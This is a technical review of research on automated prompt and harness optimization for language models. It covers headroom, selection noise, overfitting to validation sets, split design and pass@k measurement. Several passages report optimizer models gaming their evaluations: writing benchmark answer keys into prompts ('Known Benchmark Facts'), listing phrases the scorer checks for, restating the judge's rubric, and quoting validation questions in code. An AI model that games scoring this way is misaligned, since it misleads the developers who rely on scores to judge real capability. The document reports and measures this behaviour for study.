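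A larger budget raised scores only slightly. The $25 runs beat the $5 runs in two thirds of the pairings of benchmark and coding tool, by an average of 3 points. A quarter of the $25 runs stopped with more than $5 unspent. Tsui and colleagues also tried giving the agents a written guide to optimization, a separate cost-cutting phase, or two subagents to search in parallel. None of these helped consistently. The agents made much the same repairs with or without guidance, and usually spent little to find them.

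### Headroom

How much any search can gain depends on the headroom. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) defines it as

H = s_max − s_base

where s_base is the present score and s_max is the best score that any change of text could reach with the model's weights, its settings and the scoring rule held fixed. A method that only edits text can't truly gain more than H. The difficulty is that nobody can measure s_max. A better prompt proves that some headroom existed, while a failed search may only mean that the optimizer looked in the wrong place.

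Suppose the starting prompt in the ticket example labels 136 of the 200 test tickets correctly (68%) and misses 64. In 20 of the failures, the target model chose the right group but wrote "This is a billing issue" where the scoring program accepts only "billing". One sentence in the prompt can fix those. Another 14 come from customers who want to cancel because of a wrong charge, and the prompt can state the rule for them. The last 30 depend on account records that the model never sees, so no wording will help. A change of prompt can therefore raise the score to at most 170 tickets, or 85%, which leaves headroom of 17 points. Normalized gain divides the improvement by 32 points, the distance to a perfect score, so a loop that found every available improvement would get only 0.53.

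Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, divide headroom into three kinds by why the target model fails a task. In knowledge headroom, the model's weights lack the facts or abilities the task needs. In physical headroom, a limit cuts off the model's input or output. In protocol headroom, the model formats its answer wrongly or misreads the instructions, as with the 20 rejected billing labels. They claim that a better prompt can recover only protocol headroom.

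They tested the other two kinds directly. When they limited each answer to 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15, and none of six ways of producing a prompt raised it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt. On a set of very hard questions from many fields, GEPA wrote rules about chemical notation and physics approximations, but its score on held-out questions did not improve.

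The claim about knowledge is too strong as a general rule. A prompt can supply a fact if the optimizer model knows it or can learn it from the training tasks, and if later tasks need the same fact. A company's refund policy meets both conditions. The facts needed for exam questions usually don't, because each question needs different ones. Methods that can edit more than the prompt can also change physical limits. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, 13 of 20 OfficeQA runs changed the model's output length limit.

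### A finding of no gain on strong models

Yang and Li conclude more broadly that structured prompt search brings no significant accuracy gain on frontier reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They treat every optimized prompt as a hypothesis and test it against the starting prompt on the same day. Their main target model was Qwen3.8-flash. On a financial analysis task, GEPA changed the model's score by 0.0024, well within the ±0.01 that they count as noise. A search that began from rules about the model's supposed weaknesses lowered the financial score from 0.67 to about 0.13 or 0.14 in three runs.

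On some tasks the model had little room to improve, since it already scored 0.98 on contract extraction and solved all 60 problems from two years of AIME. The searches were also small, by default using 5 training tasks, 8 validation tasks, 20 held-out tasks and a search budget of 8, which Yang and Li count in rollouts. GEPA's developers allowed at least 1,839 rollouts per benchmark. Repeated runs on the same 20 tasks can agree closely and still miss a gain that would appear on 200 tasks.

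Same-day comparison matters because scores can change even when the prompt doesn't. Yang and Li ran one unchanged prompt on GPQA-Diamond twice, 48 hours apart, and its score dropped from 0.87 to 0.65. They attribute the drop to a change on the provider's side. They also found that a commercial gateway, a service that passes requests on to several companies' models, substituted another model during outages without telling users. A developer who tested the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Wednesday could mistake either change for the effect of an edit.

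The one large exception was GEPA with GPT-6 as the target model, which raised the financial score from 0.70 to 0.84. The new prompt included a block of style rules, derived from the judge's feedback, that largely restated the scoring guide. Without that block the score was 0.81. About 0.03 of the 0.14 gain came from matching the judge's rules, and the rest came from clearer task instructions, such as the order of the calculations. ESPO, an optimizer that applies a stricter test before accepting a rewrite, found no improvement on the same task with the same model.

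### Which edits go with gains

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked at single edits instead of whole searches. They collected 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from DSPy's MIPROv2, covering five models and 11 benchmarks, and compared the change in accuracy when an edit had a certain feature with the change when it didn't. They adjusted for the state of the prompt before the edit and corrected for the number of comparisons. Four associations survived:

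- On arithmetic problems, edits that added reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" did about 10 points worse than other edits.
- On logic puzzles, demands to be brief or simple went with a loss of about 8 points.
- On step-by-step tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words, edits that added redundant material did 6 points worse.
- On the same step-by-step tasks, edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning did 6 points better.

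The same addition can therefore help on one task and hurt on another, and an optimizer that tends to add reminders will do badly on some benchmarks whatever its search method. But the evidence is observational. Optimizers may add reminders because the earlier prompt was already failing, and one edit often changes several things at once. The arithmetic result comes mainly from one of two datasets, and the models already averaged 97% on those problems, so an edit could lower scores more than it could raise them.

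Gong and Wen also found almost no correlation (0.047) between how far a prompt started from a perfect score and how much it gained. Single edits are noisy, which weakens any correlation. But the result fits the definition of headroom, since you can't tell from a score of 60% how many of the remaining failures a better prompt could fix.

### Why some studies find large gains and others none

The titles *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) and *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* seem to contradict each other. The first paper compares three optimizers, all given the same fixed pool of data, on four benchmarks. A coding agent that went through the pool once raised the average held-out score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA and 5.3 for SkillOpt.

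Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six methods on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku as the target model. The optimized prompt scored below the plain starting prompt in 49% of the 72 runs. The results were no better with Nova Lite, a small Amazon model. Of the 24 average scores, one for each combination of method and task, 14 were below the starting score and 7 were above it. The best average was 2.1 points above the starting score, and the worst was 4.4 points below it.

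If the new prompts made no difference, chance alone would put about half of them below the starting score, so a failure rate of 49% doesn't mean that optimization did harm half the time. On one of the four tasks, all six methods beat the starting prompt with Claude Haiku, by up to 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimization helps only when the task rewards an output format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default.

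They also tested whether the prompts in a two-agent system need to be optimized together. They combined ten prompts for one agent with ten for the other, and the effect of one agent's prompt did not depend significantly on the other's. For systems like theirs, a developer can improve one prompt at a time.

*AgentSWE* (2026) also has mixed results. Coding agents tried to improve working starter agents. On 1,225 held-out cases, the revised agents did better than the starters on 175, worse on 125 and the same on 925. Only five runs had a statistically significant result. Three were gains, all on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, and two were losses. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the BrowseComp score from 4% to 35% but lowered the Terminal-Bench score from 25% to 17.5%.

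How much a score rises depends a good deal on where it starts. An agent that scores 4% probably has a basic fault, and fixing that one fault can allow it to complete many more tasks. GEPA gained 31 points on HotpotQA in its developers' tests but 2.8 points in tests by Li and colleagues. Most of that difference comes from the lower starting score in the developers' tests, since the final scores were only about 3 points apart.

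A poor starting prompt doesn't guarantee improvement, though. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 23.81% before the search to 13.50% after it. The score had room to rise, since a prompt that scores so low on school mathematics is almost certainly holding the model back, but GEPA misdiagnosed the failures and made them worse.

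The task also matters, often more than the search method. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Bohe Chen, 2026) compared GEPA with a simpler method, essentially APE from 2022, that chooses prompts by their validation scores without reading traces. With GPT-4.1 mini, both methods raised the average score over six benchmarks from 50.20 to 61.14, and the simpler one used 55% fewer rollouts. On individual benchmarks, GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and by nearly 5 on a set of mathematics problems, while the simpler method did better at following exact instructions, checking claims and removing private details from requests.

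The two methods differed by no more than 6 points on any benchmark, but GEPA's gain ranged from 1.7 points on exact instructions to 28.9 on HotpotQA. These are single runs, so the small gaps may not hold up in repeat runs. *Simplicity Goes Far* also reports that, with GPT-4.1 mini, giving the simple method six times as many rollouts raised its HotpotQA score from 59.0 to 63.7, compared with GEPA's 65.0. This suggests that some of GEPA's lead there came from its larger budget.

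The HotpotQA result also counts against the view that only format can improve. GEPA's prompt for that task told the target model what to look for in its second search, which is guidance on method, not format. Zhang and colleagues' explanation fits many of the repairs in *AGL-SKILL*, but they tested four tasks, too few to show that only format can improve.

How far scores rise also depends on which model does the optimizing. On OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra had the same starting program, target model and budget for test runs, so they had the same room to improve. Opus closed 63% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score, while Terra closed 14%. When a weak optimizer finds no improvement, a stronger one may therefore still find one. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that most target models improved with at least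 one optimizer, but the best optimizer varied from one target model to another. Two of the optimizers found no prompt that passed validation and returned the original.

The effect of letting the optimizer edit code as well as the prompt is harder to isolate. The largest gains, in *HarnessOpt-Bench* and *AGL-SKILL*, came from optimizers that could do both. But nearly every run in *HarnessOpt-Bench* changed both the prompt and the control loop, and Ursekar and colleagues did not test the changes separately. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* shows that changing the prompt alone can raise scores a lot, at least when the starting score is low. On its telecom benchmark, the coding agent raised the score from 19.2 to 39.2, while GEPA, working from the same data, scored slightly below the starting prompt.

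Zhang and colleagues offer a ten-minute test that a company can use to estimate its headroom, or how much scores could still rise, before paying for a search. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* lists some signs that little headroom remains, including a strong starting score and hand-written prompts that bring no improvement. These signs can mislead. On Yang and Li's financial task with GPT-6, a hand-written prompt scored only about one point higher than the starting prompt, but GEPA gained 14 points, about 10 of them from better instructions.

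## Why does the gain shrink on tasks the optimizer never saw?

An optimized prompt usually gains less on new tasks than on the tasks used to choose it. In the ticket example, the validation score rose by 13 points and the held-out score by 7. *SPLICE* (2026) reports almost no gain on reviews the search had not used from SST-5, a set of film reviews that a model grades from very negative to very positive. The search raised the validation score from 54.0 to 59.9, but the test score rose only from 56.2 to 56.3.

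One explanation is prompt-level overfitting, in which the optimizer model writes details of particular examples into the prompt instead of general rules. The other is selection noise, in which the loop keeps a prompt that did well on a small validation set by chance. Hiding tasks from the optimizer model or deleting examples from the prompt can fix overfitting, but neither reduces selection noise, which requires more validation tasks.

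### What memorization can explain

Memorized text is easy to find in optimized prompts. The 195-line prompt in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* names individual benchmark tasks and gives their exact file paths and error messages. One lesson lists phrases that the scoring program looks for in the output. *TextReg* (2026) defines the problem by the gap

Δ = (loss on new kinds of task) − (loss on the training tasks)

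where loss measures how badly the target model does. A prompt overfits when optimization lowers its training loss but widens the gap. *TextReg* adds that such prompts often grow longer and fill up with narrow instructions.

But validation tends to filter out memorized details, as it did with the Pro Annual rule in the ticket example. *P²O* (2026), which combines prompt optimization with training of the model's weights, defends GEPA on these grounds. The argument holds when an edit contains only memorized answers. However, if a rewrite contains one useful rule and ten memorized answers, the rule alone can raise the validation score enough for the whole rewrite to be accepted. A prompt can therefore be full of memorized text that contributed nothing to its validation gain.

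### A research agent with an answer key in its prompt

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two explanations on one system. The agent answers questions from a fixed collection of news articles. An orchestrator plans the work and hands searches to a researcher, and the agent then writes a report with citations. The orchestrator and researcher both ran on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 rewrote their two prompts using GEPA, with a budget of 240 rollouts.

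The score runs from 0 to 1:

score = answer gate × (0.25 × working links + 0.30 × relevant sources + 0.30 × supported claims + 0.15 × citation numbering)

The answer gate is 1 if the report gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, so a report with a wrong answer gets no credit. Language models judge whether each source is relevant and supports the claim attached to it.

Lumer and colleagues used 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 held-out test tasks, split by source article so that no two sets shared a topic. GEPA's best prompts raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the held-out tasks, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The validation result therefore overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6.

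Nearly half of the winning text consisted of training questions with their answers and source addresses, which GPT-5.5 had listed under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". The answers included the number of languages one model supports and the date of a central bank's policy. These lists took up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's. The rest included general rules to put the answer first, attach one claim to each citation, check that the page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection.

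Lumer and colleagues ran the starting and winning prompts on the 24 training questions to measure how much the answer key helped. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on the held-out tasks. It was 0.089 on the half of the questions that came from articles whose answers appear in the prompt, and 0.090 on the other half. With either prompt, the agent passed the answer gate on 92% of the questions.

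That comparison is small. The variation across the 500 test tasks implies a standard error of about 0.09 for the gain in each group of 12, so the key could have had a sizeable effect that the comparison didn't detect. The agent also already answers 92% of the questions, so a list of answers can add little. A key might help on a task where the agent often fails to find the answers.

The split is better evidence that memorization did not cause the gap. The validation topics were also absent from the training set, so a table of training answers could not have helped there. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small set with a noisy judge. Some of the gap came from the starting prompt, which scored 0.03 lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, while the winner scored 0.093 higher.

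They then repeated the whole search twice with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run.

| Search | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

All three searches produced a clear gain on held-out tasks, averaging 0.107. The third had the smallest validation gain but did better than the first on held-out tasks. The gap between validation and held-out gains varied from search to search, which Lumer and colleagues take as further evidence against memorization. This argument is weaker, since each search wrote its own prompts and may have memorized a different amount.

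### Which feedback and which rules produced the gain

GEPA normally gave GPT-5.5 separate feedback on each part of the score, for example that a link was dead or a page didn't support its claim. Lumer and colleagues ran four versions of the search twice each, varying this feedback and the scoring. They tested all the resulting prompts on the same 120 held-out tasks with the same judge.

| Scoring and feedback during the search | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
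|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained score, feedback on each part | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Three-level score, feedback on each part | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Fine-grained score, each attempt scored three times | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| One overall number, no feedback by part | +0.040 | −0.021 |

When the optimizer saw only an overall score, the average result on held-out tasks was slightly worse than the starting prompt's. Lumer and colleagues say detailed feedback is what causes the gains to transfer. That is plausible, since an overall score doesn't show what to fix. But one of the two score-only searches found no improvement to accept, so the negative average comes from the other search. The result supports detailed feedback as the better choice, but it doesn't establish that using only a score does harm.

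Scoring each attempt three times didn't raise the held-out gain or narrow the gap. Repetition averages out the judge's inconsistency, but the 24 validation tasks stay the same, and a prompt can still happen to suit them.

In another test, Lumer and colleagues stripped the winning optimized prompt of its answer key and two examples containing answers, leaving only the general rules. On 100 held-out tasks, the starting prompt scored 0.684, the rules-only prompt 0.731 and the full optimized prompt 0.767. The rules-only prompt kept 0.047 of the 0.083 gain, or about 57%.

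The intervals are too wide to treat that percentage as precise. The 95% interval is −0.011 to 0.106 for the gain from the rules alone and −0.021 to 0.096 for the further gain from the full prompt, so both include zero. Only the total gain, with an interval of 0.019 to 0.148, is clearly positive.

Lumer and colleagues made the rules-only prompt by cutting GPT-5.5's prompt down to its rules, though they call the result "hand-written" and suggest that a developer who writes down the rules gets most of the improvement. Their test shows that the rules are useful once someone has them, but not that a person would have found them unaided.

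They also checked whether the gain depended on the judges and the agent both coming from OpenAI. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. Twelve tasks are too few to establish the size of the gain, but the result gives no sign that it came from using OpenAI judges.

### How large a gain can luck produce?

Suppose a loop tries k candidate prompts on n validation tasks, and none is truly better or worse than the starting prompt. Let σ be the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a candidate's score and the starting prompt's. A candidate's measured gain is the average of these differences, so it is a random draw around zero with a standard error of σ/√n. The loop keeps the candidate with the largest of the k draws.

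The remaining step is to work out how large the largest draw tends to be. Let M be the largest of k random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let E[M] be its average over many repetitions. For any positive number t,

e^(t × E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ k × e^(t²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because e^(tM) can't exceed the sum of all k exponentials, each of which averages e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

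E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). Multiplying by the standard error gives the estimate:

expected false gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra and colleagues apply this formula to a SkillOpt run on mathematics problems, with σ = 0.24, n = 50 validation tasks and k = 20. When answers are scored right or wrong, a σ of 0.24 means about 6% of the results change from one prompt to the other. The standard error is 0.24/√50 = 0.034, and √(2 ln 20) is 2.45, so the expected false gain is 0.083, or 8.3 points. With 500 validation tasks instead of 50, it falls to 2.6 points.

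The number of tasks affects the false gain more than the number of candidates does. Going from 50 tasks to 500 cuts the false gain by 68%. Going from 20 candidates to 400 raises it by only 41%, because the false gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The formula gives an order of magnitude. It assumes that the differences in average score follow a bell curve, that every candidate has the same σ, and that no candidate has any real effect. Its result is also an upper limit on the average, and the true average approaches that limit only when k is large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that for four independent candidates the correct multiplier is 1.03, while the formula gives 1.67. For 20 candidates the correct multiplier is about 1.87, which lowers the estimate from 8.3 points to 6.3.

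Giummarra and colleagues also checked the estimate by simulation. They took the actual differences from the SkillOpt run, removed the average gain and flipped the signs at random to imitate edits that do nothing. The best of 20 such edits gained a median of 6.2 points, and more than 9.8 points in 5% of the simulations.

These figures apply to independent candidates, but successive rewrites of one prompt resemble each other, so 20 of them give fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky score. In a real loop, most rewrites are also worse than the prompt they replace. This makes high scores less likely, but luck accounts for more of any that occur.

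The formula roughly matches the gap in Lumer and colleagues' first search, which was 0.123. Their test results imply a σ of about 0.32. With 24 validation tasks and the six new candidates in that run, the formula gives 0.124, or 0.083 with the more exact multiplier. Selection noise could therefore account for most or all of the gap.

### Eight searches and their results on new tasks

Giummarra and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the optimizer to test GEPA and SkillOpt on two target models run on their own computers, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They used 500 held-out questions from HotpotQA and 250 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Every search began with a one-line prompt. The noise estimates come from the formula, and the study has none for Qwen.

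| Target model and task | Method | Validation gain | Noise estimate | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | GEPA | +1.3 | 3.8 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +0.8 | 7.9 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | GEPA | +6.0 | 3.4 | +5.6 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | GEPA | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +15.6 | n/a | −3.2 |
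| Qwen, MATH-500 | GEPA | +5.1 | n/a | +7.6 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | n/a | +3.6 |

All figures are in points. GEPA's validation score also included credit for the answer's format and for completed calls, so its two gains aren't on quite the same scale.

Among the four DeepSeek runs, only GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was larger than the formula's noise estimate, and only that gain held up on new tasks. SkillOpt's validation gain on MATH-500 was just as large but almost vanished on the test. It came from 20 attempts on 50 tasks, compared with 3 attempts on 100 tasks for GEPA.

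SkillOpt's skill for those problems also contained memorized material, including a fact about regular octahedra and a shortcut for triangles with sides of 8, 15 and 17. Both explanations fit this run, since the loop copied details from training problems into the skill and a noisy validation test didn't filter them out.

Luck alone doesn't explain why a score falls below its starting point. An edit with no real effect should leave the held-out score unchanged, but SkillOpt's edit for DeepSeek on HotpotQA happened to pass and then lowered that score by 6.2 points. The edit was an instruction to include qualifying phrases, which changed the answer "8,211" to "8,211 at the 2010 census". This was harmful because the scoring rule penalizes extra words.

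A calculation with Giummarra and colleagues' σ of 0.323 shows how that can happen. On 100 validation tasks, an edit that actually lowers the score by 6.2 points has about a 3% chance of appearing to help. If a loop tries 20 independent edits this bad, the chance that at least one will pass is roughly 40%.

The Qwen reversal is harder to explain because the validation gain of 15.6 points is well beyond the usual range of selection noise, yet the held-out score fell. The starting skill scored 0.620 on the validation questions, while the one-line starting prompt scored 0.82 on the held-out ones. A difference that large suggests that the two tests ran the model under different conditions.

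*MAGE* (2026) reports a much greater loss. With 30 training examples, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on the test, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. *MAGE* attributes the drop to overfitting on a small training set, though the scores alone can't show whether memorized examples or bad general advice caused it.

GEPA's gains on MATH-500, of 5.6 and 7.6 points, both remained significant after Giummarra and colleagues corrected for testing eight results, but SkillOpt's 3.6-point gain with Qwen did not. The DeepSeek results show that GEPA's gain transferred because a rule about how to write the final answer applies to every problem, including those the optimizer model never saw. Of the 18 problems that changed from wrong to right, 12 had previously ended without a readable answer, and 6 had a correct answer in a format that the scoring program rejected.

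### What happens with a larger validation set

If selection noise causes the gap, adding validation tasks should shrink it even when nothing else changes. Hu and Tang tested this, mostly with Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own instructions, on TREC (sorting questions by the type of answer needed), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests) and GSM8K. The optimizer got its examples of failures from a separate pool and never saw the validation tasks, so it couldn't memorize them.

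Hu and Tang fixed their design and hypotheses in advance and ran eight searches in each of four settings. The final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than the score on 600 held-out tasks when they used 16 validation tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher when they used 256. This is stronger evidence for selection noise than Lumer and colleagues' study, because Hu and Tang changed the suspected cause directly.

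The larger validation set didn't always lead to a better prompt. On TREC, the smaller Qwen model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. But on GSM8K the gain didn't reliably increase, and none of the versions Hu and Tang tried gained more than 3.1 points. More validation tasks make the reported gain more accurate, but they can't improve the prompt if the optimizer model doesn't propose a better one.

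Hu and Tang found the same pattern in GEPA with a newer target model, Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 validation tasks, GEPA measured a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On Banking77, it measured a gain of 18.8 points, but the held-out gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, it measured a gain of 6.2 points for a program that scored 0.9 points worse than the original on held-out tasks. With 256 validation tasks, the measured and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points, but the held-out gains were no larger than with 16.

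The extra validation tasks used up much of the search budget. After 1,000 rollouts with the larger set, GEPA had found only three candidates and done a tenth as many rewrites as with the smaller one. MIPROv2 tries a fixed pool of instructions, so it loses less when each test uses more rollouts. Its held-out gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points with 16 validation tasks to 11.4 with 256.

### When the optimizer can read the validation tasks

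Memorization becomes a bigger problem when the optimizer model can see the tasks that decide which candidate wins, as it can in Meta-Harness. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, built a similar loop in which Claude Opus 5 rewrites a program that answers questions about videos. They split the change in a validation score into four parts:

measured gain = true gain + fit to the validation questions − the current winner's luck + noise

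The current winner's luck has a minus sign because every new candidate has to beat a score that is probably too high.

Lin and colleagues varied how much Claude could see. In the most restricted version, it saw which questions the program got right and counts such as the number of video frames used. A second version added the questions and the records of each attempt, and a third added the video frames. The researchers estimated the true gain by measuring how much of the difference between programs' validation scores reappeared on held-out questions, and the noise by comparing scores on two random halves of the validation set. They attributed the rest of the difference to fit.

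| What the optimizer could see | True gain | Fit to the validation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Results and counts only | 54% | 31% |
| Results, questions, records and video frames | 30% | 56% |

The share due to noise stayed between 14% and 16%. The average gap between validation and held-out scores grew from 2.0 to 3.2 points. When Claude could read the validation questions, it also quoted them in its code more often than chance would predict, mostly in comments explaining a change.

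This doesn't contradict Lumer and colleagues' result, since their answer key covered only training questions. In Lin and colleagues' full-access version, Claude could write code for the questions that decided the winner. The restricted version, which hid the questions' content, still produced programs that were at least as accurate on held-out questions.

Noise can also make a loop abandon a good idea. In one run, Lin and colleagues' loop tried using more video frames, got ten more questions right and kept adding frames. In another run, a similar change got ten fewer right. The optimizer model wrote in its notes that the idea was "MINED OUT", and the winning programs never used more than 16 frames. Across 12 runs, those that moved to more frames reached 67.6% on held-out questions, compared with 64.9% for those that did not. Using more validation tasks therefore reduces the risk of rejecting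 a useful edit too soon, as well as the risk of keeping a useless one.

### Splitting the tasks and choosing a winner

A developer who divides tasks into training, validation and test sets should keep related tasks in the same set, as Lumer and colleagues did with questions about the same article. The ticket company could group its tickets by customer or by incident. If ten people report the same outage, a random split may put some of their tickets in the training set and others in the test set. A rule that names the outage would then look like a general improvement.

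Lumer and colleagues estimated this effect by writing 96 new questions about the training articles. Their winning prompts gained 0.112 on these questions, compared with 0.079 on unseen topics. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty in a sample of 96. The researchers expect memorization to be more likely in narrow fields where the same names and facts recur, as they do more in many companies' own data than in a news archive.

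Another safeguard is to hide the content of validation tasks from the optimizer model. *VERSE* (2026) gives the optimizer only a short summary: the score in each round, identifiers for the tasks that the latest edit fixed or broke, and a count of program errors. Even this summary can guide later edits towards the validation set, so *VERSE* warns that validation accuracy may still overstate test accuracy. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found, across 16 searches with Meta-Harness, that choosing the winner on a validation set helped in some cases but did not reliably prevent overfitting.

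The validation set should be as large as the budget allows, since quadrupling the number of tasks halves the expected false gain. If that would leave too little money for the search, Hu and Tang suggest a cheaper check, which is to score the starting and final prompts on 64 tasks that the loop has never used for selection. In their runs with 16 validation tasks, this removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

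Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting each edit, including a standard significance test and a rule that the winner on one half of the validation set must also win on the other. None improved the final result overall. On TREC, the significance test reduced held-out gain by 7.4 to 12.3 points because it rejected useful edits along with useless ones. Some bad edits along the way are acceptable if a sound test compares the final prompt with the original before anyone uses it.

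A developer who runs only one search could easily misjudge the method, because the same method can produce different prompts each time. Lumer and colleagues' three searches gained between 0.079 and 0.130. *AutoSaddler* (2026) ran GEPA twice on GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, and got scores of 47.9% and 50.6%, both below the original agent's 51.5%. Giummarra and colleagues repeated their Qwen searches, and SkillOpt lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.3 points the first time and 3.2 the second.

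### One final test

The held-out test should come after all the choices, including choosing among prompts from several searches. If a company tests three prompts on the held-out tasks and picks the best, those tasks have become another validation set, and the winning score is again too high. The same happens if the developer edits the prompt after a disappointing result and retests it on the same tasks, so the edited version needs fresh ones.

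The test should run the starting and final prompts on the same tasks at about the same time. A clear result requires a gain of about two standard errors, which gives a rough minimum for the number of tasks:

n = (2σ / d)²

Here d is the smallest gain worth detecting. A 3-point gain requires 256 tasks if σ is 0.24, and about 455 if σ is 0.32, the value implied by Lumer and colleagues' results. With that many tasks, a measured gain of 3 points would be only just significant, so a developer who wants to be fairly sure of detecting a true gain of that size needs about twice as many.

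Even a large test with new topics can fail to reveal a shortcut that works on every task in the benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* found that gains on ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks, were nearly as large on the test set as on the search set. But some of the improvement came from knowledge specific to that benchmark, which the stronger optimizer model had written into the harness. Testing on more held-out ALFWorld tasks would have confirmed the gain, while testing on household tasks from another source could have shown whether the agent had learned anything it could use elsewhere.

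## Does a higher score mean the system can do more?

A system can score higher on held-out tasks in two ways. It may succeed more often on tasks it already solved some of the time, which researchers call elicitation, or it may solve tasks it never solved before, which they call expansion. With the new prompt, the ticket company's model sorted 14 more held-out tickets correctly, but each prompt was run only once per ticket, so the gain could be of either kind. If the model would have sorted those tickets correctly in four runs out of ten with the old prompt, the new one mainly made it more consistent. But if it would have failed every time, the company can now sort tickets that it couldn't sort before.

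### One attempt and many attempts

To tell whether a system can solve more tasks or only solves the same ones more reliably, researchers run each task many times. They measure pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Suppose system A always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, while system B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. A has the higher pass@1, 60% to 50%, but in ten attempts B would be expected to solve nearly all 100 tasks at least once, while A would still solve only 60.

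| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| System B | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.9% |

A is the better choice for a user who takes the first answer, while B is better for a programmer who can run it several times and has tests that recognize a correct solution.

To estimate pass@k, researchers make n attempts at each task, count the c successes, and average this quantity over all the tasks:

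1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. With one success in four attempts, there are six possible pairs, three of which contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, would give 0.44 here and is too low on average.

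A task the system has "never solved" is one it failed in a limited number of attempts. A system that solves a task 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing it 64 times in a row, so one or two successes after optimization are weak evidence that the system can do something it couldn't do before.

### A small model leads for ten attempts

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to harnesses found by Meta-Harness, the search in which a coding agent reads the logs of earlier candidates and writes new candidates. Claude Opus 5 was the optimizer and could propose up to 40 harnesses per search.

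Kim and colleagues' first target model was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. It had to sort or label texts in three tasks: diagnosing a disease from a description of symptoms (Symptom2Disease), identifying the criminal charges in a case (LawBench), and identifying the ingredients of a chemical reaction (USPTO). The starting harness puts a fresh sample of labeled examples into the prompt for every attempt. The optimized harness builds a memory from the same pool of examples and looks up what is relevant to each case. For comparison, they also ran GPT-OSS-120B, about six times as large, in the starting harness. Each system made 64 attempts per task.

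| Dataset | Measure | 20B, starting harness | 20B, optimized harness | 120B, starting harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | pass@1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| | pass@64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| LawBench | pass@1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| | pass@64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO | pass@1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| | pass@64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On LawBench, the small model with the optimized harness beats the large one by 16 points on the first attempt. The lead is gone by the eleventh attempt, and at 64 attempts the small model trails by 4 points. That gap is four cases out of 100, which would prove little by itself, but the small model also finished behind on the other two datasets. Kim and colleagues also ran the full search three times, and all three optimized systems trailed the large model at 64 attempts.

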